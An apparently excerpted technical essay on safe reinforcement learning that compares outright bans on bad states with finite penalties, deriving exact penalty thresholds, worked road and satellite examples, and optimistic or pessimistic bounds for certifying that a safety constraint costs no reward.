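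The original optimal policy incurs at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in penalties, so the best penalised score is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ below the original optimum. Any policy that achieves this score has at least as high a score without the penalties, which proves the bound.

If $\varepsilon=0$, there is no loss for any $\lambda$. Lipton and colleagues point out that one optimal policy staying out of the danger zone is enough for this. If $\varepsilon>0$, the guarantee weakens as the penalty grows. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005 when $\lambda=0.5$, but when $\lambda=100$ the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because scores can't differ by more than 1. The danger zone also includes states close to a catastrophe, so avoiding only the catastrophe itself is not enough to guarantee zero loss.

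The converse of the preservation result is false. A policy that is safe and optimal after the change may not have been optimal before it. With $q=0.05$, for example, the long road is best only because of the ban. So if a driver avoids the ditch under a ban or a heavy penalty, its policy may still have a lower value than the best policy of the original problem. To find out, the designer has to compare the policy's value with $V^*$.

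A policy can also stay optimal after the change without being safe, as the shortcut does at $q=0.05$ under the earlier penalty of 2. But a policy that stays optimal from a safe state $s$ under every penalty must be safe. If it had any chance of entering $B$, its value would fall without limit as the penalty grew, eventually dropping below $V_C(s)$, which some safe policy achieves at any penalty.

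### Comparison with an inactive constraint

Ordinary optimisation also has constraints that do not lower the maximum. Suppose the task is to maximise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)\le d$. The constraint is inactive if the solution has $g(x)<d$. Its Lagrange multiplier, which measures how fast the maximum rises as $d$ increases, is then zero.

A loose ban also has no effect on the maximum. But because the probability of entering $B$ can't be negative, every safe policy meets the limit of zero exactly, whether the ban is loose or tight.

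When the budget for expected cost is positive, a policy can stay below it. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if every unconstrained optimal policy exceeds the budget, then every constrained optimal policy uses all of it. If some of the budget were left, mixing in a little of an unconstrained optimal policy would raise the reward while keeping the cost within the budget.

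In the earlier tractor case, where $q=0.2$, the shortcut is worth 8.64 and the long road 8.1. Suppose landing in the ditch has a cost of 1 and the limit on the expected cost is again 0.1. The best policy within this limit takes the shortcut on half of all trips, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and a value of 8.37.

The mixing argument doesn't work for a ban, since mixing in even a little of an unsafe policy violates it. So the designer can't tell from a policy that meets the limit exactly whether the ban rules out a policy with higher reward.

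The multiplier is more informative. Put a price $\lambda$ on the discounted chance of entering $B$, and maximise

$$V^\pi(s)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T]$$

over all policies, where $T$ is the time of entry as before. At a price of zero, this is the original problem, with maximum $V^*(s)$. A zero multiplier therefore gives the correct constrained value exactly when the ban is loose. It may still give an unsafe policy if there are ties, as it does at the junction when $q=0.1$.

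### Rewards for success only

Some reward functions make the best policy avoid the bad states without a ban. Massiani and colleagues consider deterministic tasks with absorbing failure states, where success earns a positive reward and everything else earns zero. They conclude that the best policy is safe wherever it can complete the task.

The proof is simple when the reward comes once, on arrival at an absorbing goal. In a state where $V^*(s)$ is positive, an optimal action either reaches the goal or leads to a state $s'$ with

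$$V^*(s')=\frac{V^*(s)}{\gamma}>0,$$

because the move itself earns nothing. A bad state is worth zero, so no optimal action leads into $B$. This makes every optimal policy safe from $s$.

If success is out of reach, every action is worth zero, so an optimal policy may enter $B$. If a safe alternative exists, any positive penalty for entering $B$ makes that alternative better. In the satellite example of Massiani and colleagues, the reward is 1 at an equilibrium point and 0 elsewhere. The satellite can reach this point from every state in the viability kernel, so safety doesn't require a penalty.

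At least one optimal policy is also safe when rewards depend only on the state, are never negative inside $K$ and are never positive outside it. Once a path leaves $K$, it earns nothing more, so staying in $K$ would have been at least as good.

A penalty for every move can break this condition. Suppose each move, including waiting, has a reward of −2, and reaching the goal adds 10. With $\gamma=0.9$, a driver six moves from the goal gets a discounted return of about −3.5 by going there. If one move into the ditch ends the trip, the driver gets a better return, −2, by choosing the ditch. Rewards outside $K$ can also break it. Massiani and colleagues also try rewarding the satellite for being near the equilibrium position at any speed, so it can collect rewards when it is already moving too fast to avoid failure.

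The result can fail when transitions are random, even if the only reward is for success. In the road example with $q=0.05$, which has such a reward, the shortcut is still the best choice although the long road is certain to succeed. The shortcut's average next value is $0.95\times10+0.05\times0=9.5$, which equals $8.55/0.9$, as the Bellman equation requires. The equation constrains only this average, so one of the possible next states can still be the ditch.

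For a general discount factor, the long road is worth $10\gamma^2$ and the shortcut $10\gamma(1-q)$, so the shortcut is better whenever

$$q<1-\gamma.$$

If $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the interaction ends at each step, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the extra move on the long road carries a 10% risk of losing the reward. A shortcut with a 5% risk is more likely to reach it. The long road becomes the best choice when $\gamma$ is above 0.95.

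A discount factor close enough to 1 also works in any other finite MDP with a single reward at an absorbing goal, if some policy is certain to reach the goal from the starting state. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value of each policy approaches the reward times its probability of reaching the goal. There are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so when $\gamma$ is above some threshold that depends on the MDP, every optimal one is certain to reach the goal and so never enters an absorbing bad state.

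### Problems without discounting

Setting $\gamma=1$ can make the total reward infinite. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) assumes that values are finite. Under this assumption, an MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy. The equality theorem still holds, because the constrained problem is a finite MDP of the same kind and so has an optimal policy too. However, the test based on optimal actions can fail, because $Q^*$ may no longer determine which policies are optimal.

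Suppose there is no long road, and the driver at the junction can either wait, with zero reward, or take the shortcut with $q=0.05$. Without discounting, taking the shortcut now and taking it after waiting one step both have value 9.5, so both actions have $Q^*=V^*$ and step 2 keeps both. Step 3 deletes the shortcut but keeps the junction, because waiting is safe. The test therefore wrongly shows no loss, since a driver who always waits gets no reward and $V_C$ is zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, waiting one step lowers the value from 8.55 to about 7.70, so step 2 deletes waiting and the test gives the right answer.

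The proof of the test fails here because the current state's value stays at 9.5 as long as the driver waits, so the leftover term never shrinks to zero. One way to restore the test is to require every policy to eventually reach an absorbing state with no further reward.

The test also works for runs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting if each combination of state and step counts as a separate state, because every value is zero after the last step. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) study such runs in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*. Working backwards from the last step, they count an action as safe if its average cost is within a limit and all its possible next states are safe. A state can therefore be safe at one step and unsafe at another. For example, a car going too fast to stop before an obstacle is safe if the run ends before it gets there,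 and unsafe otherwise.

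## What must entering an absorbing bad state cost for the optima to agree?

If every optimal policy of the original problem enters the bad states, the designer has to solve the constrained problem instead. Solving it directly requires the safe set. Alternatively, the designer can make the bad states absorbing, impose a penalty $p$ for entering them, and use an ordinary MDP solver. This gives the right answer only if $p$ is an exact penalty, meaning a finite penalty at which the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal policies.

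### Absorption and the sign of the rewards

Sometimes absorption alone is enough to make the optima agree. Suppose $q=0.2$ and the tractor makes the ditch worth 9. The shortcut is then worth $0.9\,(0.8\times10+0.2\times9)=8.82$, so the best policy of the original problem takes it. If the trip ends at the ditch, the shortcut drops to 7.2 as before and the long road is best. The long road would stay best even if ending in the ditch earned a reward, as long as the reward was below 5.

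Absorption works here because it removes the reward of 9 that the driver would have collected later. If the designer wants the tractor to keep coming, an entry penalty is needed instead, and any penalty above 4 is enough. Massiani and colleagues note that their results also extend to bad states that are not absorbing, but the penalty threshold is then higher, to offset the rewards still available after a failure.

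Cancelling future rewards has the opposite effect when those rewards are negative. Suppose a machine has one safe state, where every step gives a reward of $-1$, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying safe for ever is worth $-1/(1-0.9)=-10$. The machine can also move to an absorbing bad state, with a reward of $-1$ for the move and a penalty $p$ on arrival one step later, so moving is worth $-1-0.9p$. With no penalty this is $-1$, so the optimal policy enters the bad state immediately. Only a penalty above 10 prevents this. If the penalty instead applies when the machine leaves the safe state, it isn't discounted, and anything above 9 is enough.

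A short calculation explains the number 10. Suppose the designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward of every step before the process enters $B$ at time $T$. The total bonus is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^T\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy and the second is an entry penalty of $c/(1-\gamma)$, so a bonus of $c$ per step leads to the same choice of policy as that penalty. A penalty of 1 per step is a bonus of $-1$, which at $\gamma=0.9$ acts like a reward of 10 for entering the bad state.

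Roboticists call a positive $c$ an "alive bonus". At $\gamma=0.99$, an alive bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 100 for falling over. The two are equivalent only if the bonus continues in every state outside $B$, including the goal. Otherwise it rewards the agent for delaying its arrival at the goal. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the best policy in an MDP that runs forever, but it can when some states end the process.

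### The threshold in systems without randomness

Massiani and colleagues mainly study how large the penalty must be in general, and they answer this for deterministic systems. They prove that there is a finite threshold $p^*$ above which $V_p$ is always a safe value function, so every optimal policy of the penalised problem also solves the constrained one.

The theorem assumes that from any state outside the safe set $K$, every course of action enters $B$ within $T_f$ moves. This always holds in a finite deterministic system, where $T_f$ is the number of the last round in which the deletion algorithm removes a state.

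The proof starts from a condition that compares the two sides of the boundary of $K$. Let $R_{\text{leave}}$ be the highest reward of any move that leaves $K$, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ the lowest reward of any move that stays in it. The condition is

$$R_{\text{leave}}+\gamma\max_{s\notin K}V_p(s)\;<\;R_{\text{stay}}+\gamma\min_{s\in K}V_C(s).$$

In words, the most attractive way of leaving $K$ is worse than the least attractive way of staying. This is enough for the optima to agree. A policy that starts in $K$ and eventually fails must leave $K$ at some point, and it can't return, because any state from which it could return would itself be in $K$. Another policy can copy it up to its last moment in $K$ and then act optimally among safe policies. Both earn the same reward up to that moment, and by the condition the second earns more afterwards, so no failing policy is optimal. The optimal policies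 are therefore all safe, and since they never incur the penalty, they maximise the original reward among safe policies.

It remains to choose $p$ so that the condition holds. Let $R_{\text{out}}$ be the highest reward available outside $K$, or zero if that reward is negative. A run that starts outside $K$ and enters $B$ after $n$ moves is worth at most

$$R_{\text{out}}\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{n}p.$$

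This bound is highest when $n=T_f$, since a run that delays failure for as long as possible collects the most reward and discounts the penalty most heavily. Putting this worst case into the condition and solving for $p$ gives

$$p^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma}-\min_{s\in K}V_C(s)\right].$$

Massiani and colleagues use $T_f+1$ instead of $T_f$ inside the bracket, because in their model the bad state still yields one reward. For the machine that loses 1 per step, we have $T_f=0$, equal rewards for the two moves, and a lowest safe value of $-10$. The formula therefore gives $p^*=10$, as before.

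In general the formula gives a penalty that is sufficient but larger than necessary, because it compares the best state outside $K$ with the worst state inside, even if no single move involves a choice between them. The excess doesn't change the optimum, since above the threshold $V_p$ equals $V_C$ throughout the safe set, and raising $p$ further only lowers the values outside it.

### Delayed failures and patience

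The factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ can dominate the other terms in the formula. At $\gamma=0.9$, it is about 2.9 if failure can be delayed by 10 steps and about 194 if it can be delayed by 50. The agent discounts the penalty over the steps between the mistake and the failure, so the penalty has to be large enough to deter the mistake even after discounting.

A more patient agent feels the penalty more strongly. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor for 50 steps is only about 1.7. But patience also makes an unpleasant safe life look worse, as an example by Massiani and colleagues shows. A robot drives along a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it can rest at no cost. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls and then breaks. Rewards at time $t$ carry the weight $e^{-t/\tau}$, so a larger $\tau$ means more patience. If the shelf has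 length $L$, the robot's speed is $v$ and the fall takes time $T_f$, the robot at the edge stays on the shelf only if

$$p>\tau\big(2-e^{-L/(v\tau)}\big)e^{T_f/\tau}-\tau.$$

With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a fall that takes one unit of time, the threshold is about 59 for $\tau=0.2$. It drops to about 4.2 for $\tau=1.5$, then rises to about 5.4 for $\tau=10$. The threshold is high for small $\tau$ because the robot heavily discounts the crash at the end of the fall. A large $\tau$ gives the crash more weight, but it also gives more weight to the long drive to the far end.

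In the same example, a smaller penalty is enough if the designer penalises the robot for going over the edge instead of for hitting the floor, because the exponential factor disappears. Massiani and colleagues conclude more generally that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. For the speeding car, this would mean a penalty for approaching the obstacle too fast to stop. But the designer then has to know where the safe set ends, and a penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

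Their satellite example shows how much the details of the reward matter. Two reward functions that look as harmless as a reward for reaching the equilibrium point require much larger penalties:

| Reward per step | Penalty required |
|---|---|
| 1 at the equilibrium point, otherwise 0 | Any above 0 |
| 1 near the equilibrium position, at any speed | 111 |
| A cost for using the thruster, and a further cost of 1 at high speed | 136 |

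In the second row, doomed satellites can still collect rewards. In the third, staying safe can require manoeuvres that greatly reduce the reward. With a discount factor of 0.6, no policy in the second row can collect more than 2.5 in total, yet the penalty must be over forty times that. Heavy discounting of distant failures probably accounts for much of the penalty's size.

These examples suggest some rules for a designer who knows roughly where the safe set lies. Adding rewards inside it or costs outside it never raises the threshold and may lower it, but adding rewards outside it or costs inside it can raise the threshold. For example, with a penalty of 1, the satellite that earns rewards at any speed still has some doomed states with higher values than some safe ones.

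### Random transitions

The deterministic proof relies on a policy that leaves the safe set being certain to fail. In the road example, a driver who takes the shortcut usually arrives. The penalty therefore has to make a policy suboptimal even if the policy incurs it only occasionally, which requires a different calculation.

For a policy $\pi$ that starts in a safe state $s$, define the reward that it collects before any failure and its discounted risk of failure:

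$$G^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad F^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T].$$

Its value in the penalised problem is $G^\pi(s)-pF^\pi(s)$. A safe policy has $F^\pi(s)=0$, so the best safe policy is worth $V_C(s)$ at every penalty. An unsafe policy is worse than this exactly when

$$G^\pi(s)-pF^\pi(s)<V_C(s).$$

Massiani and colleagues use the same inequality in their proof. Solving it for $p$ gives the threshold for a finite MDP with random moves:

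$$p^*(s)=\max_{\pi:\,F^\pi(s)>0}\ \frac{G^\pi(s)-V_C(s)}{F^\pi(s)},$$

where the maximum runs over deterministic stationary policies. It is the largest amount of reward that any unsafe policy gains per unit of discounted risk. There are only finitely many such policies and each has a positive risk, so $p^*(s)$ is finite.

Above the threshold, every optimal policy is safe from $s$, including policies that randomise or use memory. If such a policy were optimal and had some chance of entering $B$, a path of optimal actions would lead from $s$ to $B$, and a deterministic stationary policy that followed this path would also be optimal and unsafe. Exactly at the threshold, a safe and an unsafe policy tie. Below it, some unsafe policy beats every safe one. So this formula, unlike the earlier one, gives the smallest possible threshold.

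On a graph of value against penalty, each policy is a straight line that starts at height $G^\pi(s)$ and falls at rate $F^\pi(s)$. The lines of safe policies are horizontal. $V_p(s)$ is the height of the highest line at each penalty, so it falls more and more gently until it meets the horizontal line at height $V_C(s)$ when the penalty reaches $p^*(s)$.

On the road, the only rival to the long road is the shortcut, with $G=9(1-q)$ and $F=0.9q$. The threshold is

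$$p^*=\frac{9(1-q)-8.1}{0.9q}=\frac1q-10.$$

| $q$ | Gain from the shortcut, before penalties | Discounted risk | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.18 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.009 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 0.891 | 0.0009 | 990 |

The negative threshold at $q=0.2$ is the consolation prize of 5 described earlier. For $q$ below 0.1, the penalty has to be larger the rarer the accident is. The gain from the shortcut never exceeds 0.9, but the probability of incurring the penalty shrinks towards zero. A penalty of 100, ten times the reward, is large enough for the optima to agree at $q=0.01$. At $q=0.001$ it is too small, so the driver still takes the shortcut and ends up in the ditch on one trip in a thousand.

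At $q=0$ the shortcut is safe and the constrained problem allows it. No finite penalty is exact for every value of $q$, so a designer who picks $p$ needs a positive lower limit on the nonzero values of $q$. The ban doesn't need this limit because it depends only on whether an accident is possible.

The threshold also depends on the starting state. Suppose $q=0.05$ and the driver starts at home, where the alternative is a bus worth 7.5. Driving to the junction and taking the shortcut is worth 7.695 before penalties and has a discounted risk of 0.0405, so the threshold at home is $(7.695-7.5)/0.0405\approx4.8$. With a penalty of 6, the best policy from home is to take the bus, which is safe. But a driver already at the junction still takes the shortcut, because the threshold there is 10. For the policy to be safe from every state in $K$, the penalty must exceed the largest threshold among those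 states.

The designer can find $p^*(s)$ without listing every policy. They start with $p=0$, solve the penalised problem, and check whether its value exceeds $V_C(s)$. If it does, the solution is an unsafe policy whose ratio of gain to risk exceeds the current $p$, and this ratio becomes the next $p$. The procedure stops after finitely many rounds because the ratio rises every time. However, it uses $V_C(s)$, and a designer who knows this value has usually solved the constrained problem already. The exact threshold is mainly useful for explaining why a given penalty fails. To choose a penalty in advance, the designer needs a bound that requires less knowledge.

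### Penalties from the range of the rewards

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, gave such a bound for deterministic systems. It uses only the highest and lowest possible rewards, $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$, and a horizon $H^*$ within which every doomed state leads to a violation. In their version the agent stays in the bad state and pays $C$ at every step from then on, which amounts to a single penalty of $p=C/(1-\gamma)$ on entry. They show that safe actions are better than unsafe ones if

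$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

The proof compares an unsafe action at its best, earning $r_{\max}$ per step until the violation and $-C$ per step for ever after, with a safe action at its worst, earning $r_{\min}$ per step for ever. As defined, $H^*$ counts from the first doomed state, so the move into that state adds a step and the exponent should strictly be $H^*+1$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this raises the first term by only about 1%.

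With $\gamma=0.99$, a horizon of 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula as published requires $C$ to be above 0.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. If the rewards range from −1 to 1, the single penalty rises to about 121, because a policy that avoids the bad states may now receive negative rewards.

Thomas and colleagues built a learning algorithm around this formula and tested it on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward, and an episode ended when a robot fell over or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. They removed the usual alive bonus so that the reward would not already include the safety rule. The algorithm learned to predict the robot's movements, simulated ten steps ahead, and recalculated $C$ from the rewards seen so far.

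In these 2022 experiments, the algorithm earned at least as much reward as four earlier safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. The same learner with $C=0$ learned about as fast but fell more often. When the researchers set $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning.

The results show that the penalty is useful in practice, but they don't test the theorem. For learned predictions, the guarantee requires the agent to plan for the worst outcome possible under its models. Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction instead, because planning for the worst made the robots too cautious to explore. The theorem also concerns the optimal policy, which a robot in training hasn't found yet.

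An appendix to the paper outlines an extension to random moves. Safe actions may now carry a risk of up to $x$, and unsafe ones lead to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $y$. The resulting formula divides by $y\gamma^H-x$. But Thomas and colleagues also state that $y$ can't be larger than $x$, which makes this number negative and the formula invalid. The argument does work if safe actions carry no risk at all, as under a ban. It then gives

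$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{y\,\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max},$$

which is the deterministic formula with the discount multiplied by the chance of failure. On the road with $q=0.05$, we have $H=1$, $y=0.05$ and rewards between 0 and 10. The formula requires $C$ to be above 212, or a single penalty of about 2,122, although anything above 10 is enough. It is so cautious because it allows for a reward of 10 at every step, while the road pays 10 only once.

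*The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the same construction to language models. It trains a small "student" model to solve mathematical problems while keeping its reasoning close to that of a larger "teacher". The student violates the constraint if, at any point in its answer, the text so far is too improbable on average under the teacher. Later text can't undo a violation, so the violated state is absorbing, and the student receives $-n$ at every step from then on.

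Zimmer and colleagues prove that the best value converges as $n$ goes to infinity. If the limiting problem has an optimal policy with finite value, that policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1. If the answers have a maximum length, a finite $n$ is also enough. Adding a word to a text is a deterministic move and there are finitely many texts, so the theorem for deterministic systems applies whenever the student can complete an answer without a violation. The trained student, however, satisfied the constraint almost always in training but only about 80% of the time on new problems.

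Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large penalties, and otherwise produce either too much caution or persistent violations. A penalty below the threshold explains the violations. When bad states are banned outright, any penalty above the threshold gives the same optimum as the ban, so excessive caution must have another cause, possibly the learning process. When the rule allows some risk, a large penalty can cause excessive caution by ruling out policies that the rule permits.

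### Continuous states and time

Finite problems have an exact penalty because they have finitely many policies, or a limit on how long a failure can be delayed. Continuous problems may have neither. For example, if a pole tips over at a speed proportional to its lean, and starts with a tiny lean $\delta$ that its motor is too weak to correct, the time until it falls grows like $\log(1/\delta)$. No single $T_f$ bounds this time for every starting lean, so the theorem for deterministic systems doesn't apply.

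Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption conflicts with the smooth equations engineers normally use. An exact penalty may still exist for such equations, but proving it would take a finer condition than one that compares values on the two sides of the boundary.

They argue that the equations are wrong about this, not the assumption. A standard model of walking implies that some robots could stumble for infinitely many steps before an inevitable fall. But in numerical calculations for this and similar models, a walker that can avoid falling at all can always stop within two steps. Landing honeybees slow down so that, in theory, they never touch the ground, yet they land because their legs reach it first. Dividing the states into a finite grid also restores the bound, which is how the satellite example satisfies the assumption.

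Many continuous problems use another kind of penalty. The bad region is not absorbing, and the process incurs a penalty for as long as it stays there, at a rate that depends on its distance from the permitted region. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, study the case where the rate is that distance, or its square, divided by a small number $\varepsilon$. Both versions are capped. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the best penalised value converges to the constrained value, but Kim and colleagues point out that the process may still leave the permitted region at any finite penalty.

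One of their test problems is simple enough to solve by hand. A point moves along a line with velocity $a$ between −1 and 1, incurs a cost of $1-a$ per unit of time, and must not go past a wall on its right. Costs at time $t$ have weight $e^{-t}$. Moving right at full speed costs nothing, so the best safe policy is to do that until the point reaches the wall and then stop, which costs 1 per unit of time from then on.

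Integrating the cost by parts shows that being a distance $y$ beyond the wall saves $y$ per unit of time. Whether the point crosses the wall depends on how this saving compares with the penalty very close to the wall:

| Penalty | Saving minus penalty | Best distance beyond the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, $y^2/\varepsilon$ per unit of time | $y-y^2/\varepsilon$ per unit of time | $\varepsilon/2$ |
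| Distance, $y/\varepsilon$ per unit of time | $y-y/\varepsilon$ per unit of time | 0 if $\varepsilon<1$ |
| Single payment $p$, after which the run ends | $1-p$ in total | 0 if $p>1$ |

The table leaves out the caps, which make no difference here when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With the squared distance, the penalty for a small step past the wall is proportional to the square of the step, while the saving is proportional to the step itself, so the point always crosses, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The plain distance and the single payment are exact penalties because they outweigh the saving for even the smallest step.

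Kim and colleagues use the squared distance in their experiments. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, one of their settings, the ideal solution holds the point 0.015 beyond the wall forever. This lowers the total cost by at most $\varepsilon/4=0.0075$, compared with a constrained cost of 1 for a point that starts at the wall. The penalised value is thus within 1% of the constrained value, even though the policy breaks the rule almost all the time. This may not matter for a soft boundary. If crossing the wall is catastrophic, the designer can't rely on the values being close and has to check where the policy goes.

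Solving a continuous problem on a computer adds another source of violations. The method of Kim and colleagues replaces smooth motion with random jumps of size $h$ between grid points. In one of their settings for this test problem, a point that steers away from the wall at full speed still has about a 4.5% chance of jumping towards it. No policy on the grid is therefore certain to avoid the wall, and the deletion algorithm would delete every state.

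Kim and colleagues prove that these accidental crossings add at most a constant times $h/\varepsilon$ to the cost of a policy that steers inwards at the boundary. If $h$ stays fixed while the penalty grows, the solver adds more and more cost for jumps that no policy can prevent. The remedy is to refine the grid as the penalty grows. When they kept $h$ at half of $\varepsilon$ and reduced $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.003, the typical error in this test problem fell from 0.043 to 0.00017.

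## Can one show that nothing is lost without solving the original problem?

An exact penalty leads to the best safe policy but doesn't show how much the ban reduces the reward. The test based on optimal actions shows whether any reward is lost, but it needs $V^*$. Computing $V^*$ means solving the original problem, including everything that can happen after the process leaves the safe set. The region outside may be much larger than the safe set, and the designer may have no good model of it. Sometimes a rough upper bound on the value of the states outside is enough to show that no reward is lost.

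### An optimistic value for everything outside

Choose a region $E$ that contains no bad states, such as the safe set $K$. Replace all the states outside $E$ with one absorbing state, OUT, that is worth a fixed amount $u$. If $\tau$ is the time at which the process leaves $E$, the smaller problem is

$$W_u(s)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{\tau}u\Big].$$

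This has the same form as the penalised problem, with $p=-u$. But here $u$ must be optimistic, meaning that it is at least $V^*(s')$ for every outside state $s'$ that the process can enter directly from $E$. With such a $u$, if an optimal policy for the smaller problem never leaves $E$ when started in $s$, it is also optimal from $s$ in the original problem.

To prove this, take any policy of the original problem and use it in the smaller one until it leaves $E$. Up to that point it earns the same in both. It then receives $u$, which is at least as much as any policy could earn from there. So $W_u(s)\ge V^*(s)$. A policy $\pi$ that stays in $E$ has the same value in both problems, so if it is optimal in the smaller one,

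$$V^\pi(s)=W_u(s)\ge V^*(s)\ge V^\pi(s),$$

and all of these are equal. Since $\pi$ also avoids $B$, the ban costs nothing from $s$, by the equality theorem.

If every optimal policy of the smaller problem stays in $E$, then every optimal policy of the original problem does too. If an optimal policy of the original problem left $E$, its value in the smaller problem would be at least $V^*(s)=W_u(s)$, so it would be optimal there too, which contradicts the assumption.

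To apply this to the road example, suppose the shortcut always leads to a midpoint. Driving on from there reaches the goal and its reward of 10 with probability $1-q$, and otherwise ends the trip in the ditch, so $w=0$. The midpoint is worth $10(1-q)$, and the shortcut is worth $9(1-q)$, as on the original road. The region $E$ is the safe set, which consists of the junction, the two stretches of the long road and the goal. In the smaller problem, the shortcut is worth $0.9u$ and the long road 8.1, so the certificate rules out the shortcut if $u<9$.

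No trip can earn more than 10, so 10 is always a valid bound, but using it makes the shortcut appear to be worth 9, and the certificate fails. At $q=0.2$ the midpoint is worth 8, and any bound from 8 to 9 proves that the long road is optimal, even at exactly 9, where the routes tie in the smaller problem. At $q=0.05$ the midpoint is worth 9.5, so no valid bound can succeed.

The designer doesn't have to know $q$ exactly. If accident records show that $q$ is at least 0.15, the midpoint is worth at most 8.5, which is low enough to conclude that the restriction loses nothing.

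How tight the bound must be depends on the starting state. For a driver at home with a bus worth 7.5, going to the junction and taking the shortcut is worth at most $0.81u$, so any bound up to about 9.26 is tight enough. With $q=0.08$, the midpoint is worth 9.2, and a bound of 9.25 would prove that the ban does not lower the value at home, although it does lower the value at the junction.

Using a single value for everything outside can also make the certificate fail. On the original road, the shortcut leads directly to either the track, worth 10, or the ditch, worth 0. A single OUT state must be worth at least 10 to bound the track's value, so the certificate fails for every $q$. Giving each outside state its own upper bound avoids this problem. The proof still works, and at $q=0.2$ the shortcut is then worth $0.9\,(0.8\times10+0.2\times0)=7.2$.

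### What a pessimistic value can show

Now suppose OUT is worth $\ell$, a lower bound on the value of the states outside. At $q=0.05$, a cautious designer might value the midpoint at zero. The best policy of the smaller problem then takes the long road and never leaves the region. The shortcut is still better in the original problem, so the fact that this policy stays inside does not prove that nothing is lost. If it is possible to stay inside, a low enough value for OUT will make the best policy of the smaller problem do so, just as a heavy penalty would.

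A pessimistic value does give a lower bound on $V^*$. Take the best policy of the smaller problem and, once it leaves $E$, continue optimally in the original problem. This earns at least $\ell$ from the point of leaving, so $W_\ell(s)\le V^*(s)$. With $E=K$, the two runs bracket the loss:

$$W_\ell(s)-V_C(s)\ \le\ V^*(s)-V_C(s)\ \le\ W_u(s)-V_C(s).$$

If the upper end is zero, the ban is loose. If the lower end is above zero, the ban is tight, and the designer knows this without having found the original optimum. At the junction, the bracket depends on what the designer knows about $q$:

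| Known range of $q$ | Value of the midpoint | $V^*$ at the junction | Loss from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 1 | 0 to 8.5 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 8 to 9.5 | 8.1 to 8.55 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | 9.2 to 9.8 | 8.28 to 8.82 | 0.18 to 0.72 |

The middle row leaves open whether the ban costs anything.

### Envelopes

In the 1990s, researchers in automated planning used an OUT state for a different purpose, to find a reasonable policy quickly. *Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1993) calls the region an "envelope". Its planner starts with a chain of states from the start to the goal, finds the best policy for the envelope plus OUT, adds states that this policy is likely to fall into, and repeats until time runs out.

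They tested it on a simulated robot crossing an office floor with 166 locations and four headings, or 664 states. Most moves succeeded with probability 0.8, and the robot received a reward of −1 per step until it reached its goal. Over 620 runs, the planner found a good policy early and typically came close to the optimum before a standard method had solved the whole floor.

In one example, the shortest path runs past a stairwell that the robot can't leave once it has fallen in. The best policy took this path while the stairwell was outside the envelope, but went round the stairwell once the planner had added it. OUT was worth −4,000 and the discount factor was 0.999999, so losing 1 per step forever in the stairwell was worth −1,000,000. The value for OUT was therefore far too optimistic for the stairwell, and it was far too pessimistic for a corridor from which the robot could safely reach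 its goal in a few dozen steps. Because the value is neither an upper nor a lower bound, it can't certify anything, and Dean and colleagues don't claim that it can. They suggest setting it to an estimate of the value of the state where the robot lands, minus a penalty for planning again.

The longer paper *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains* (1995) says that, in general, only extending the envelope to the whole state space guarantees that the policy improves. It also warns against dropping states just because the robot is unlikely to visit them. The policy may avoid a state because the planner knows it is bad, and deleting the state removes the reason for avoiding it.

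In this robot problem, 0 would be a valid optimistic value for OUT, since no reward is positive. With that value, however, the best policy in a small envelope would be to head for the nearest edge. The robot's moves are also unreliable, with an average of 15.6 possible successors per state, so an envelope it is certain never to leave must include every state it might slip into.

If the policy rarely leaves, one can still bound how much reward it loses. Let $F$ be the discounted probability of leaving under an optimal policy of the optimistic problem. If this policy is sure to earn at least $\ell$ after leaving, its value in the original problem is at most $F(u-\ell)$ below $V^*$. With $F=0.001$ and $u-\ell=100$, it loses at most 0.1. This bound doesn't show that the policy is safe.

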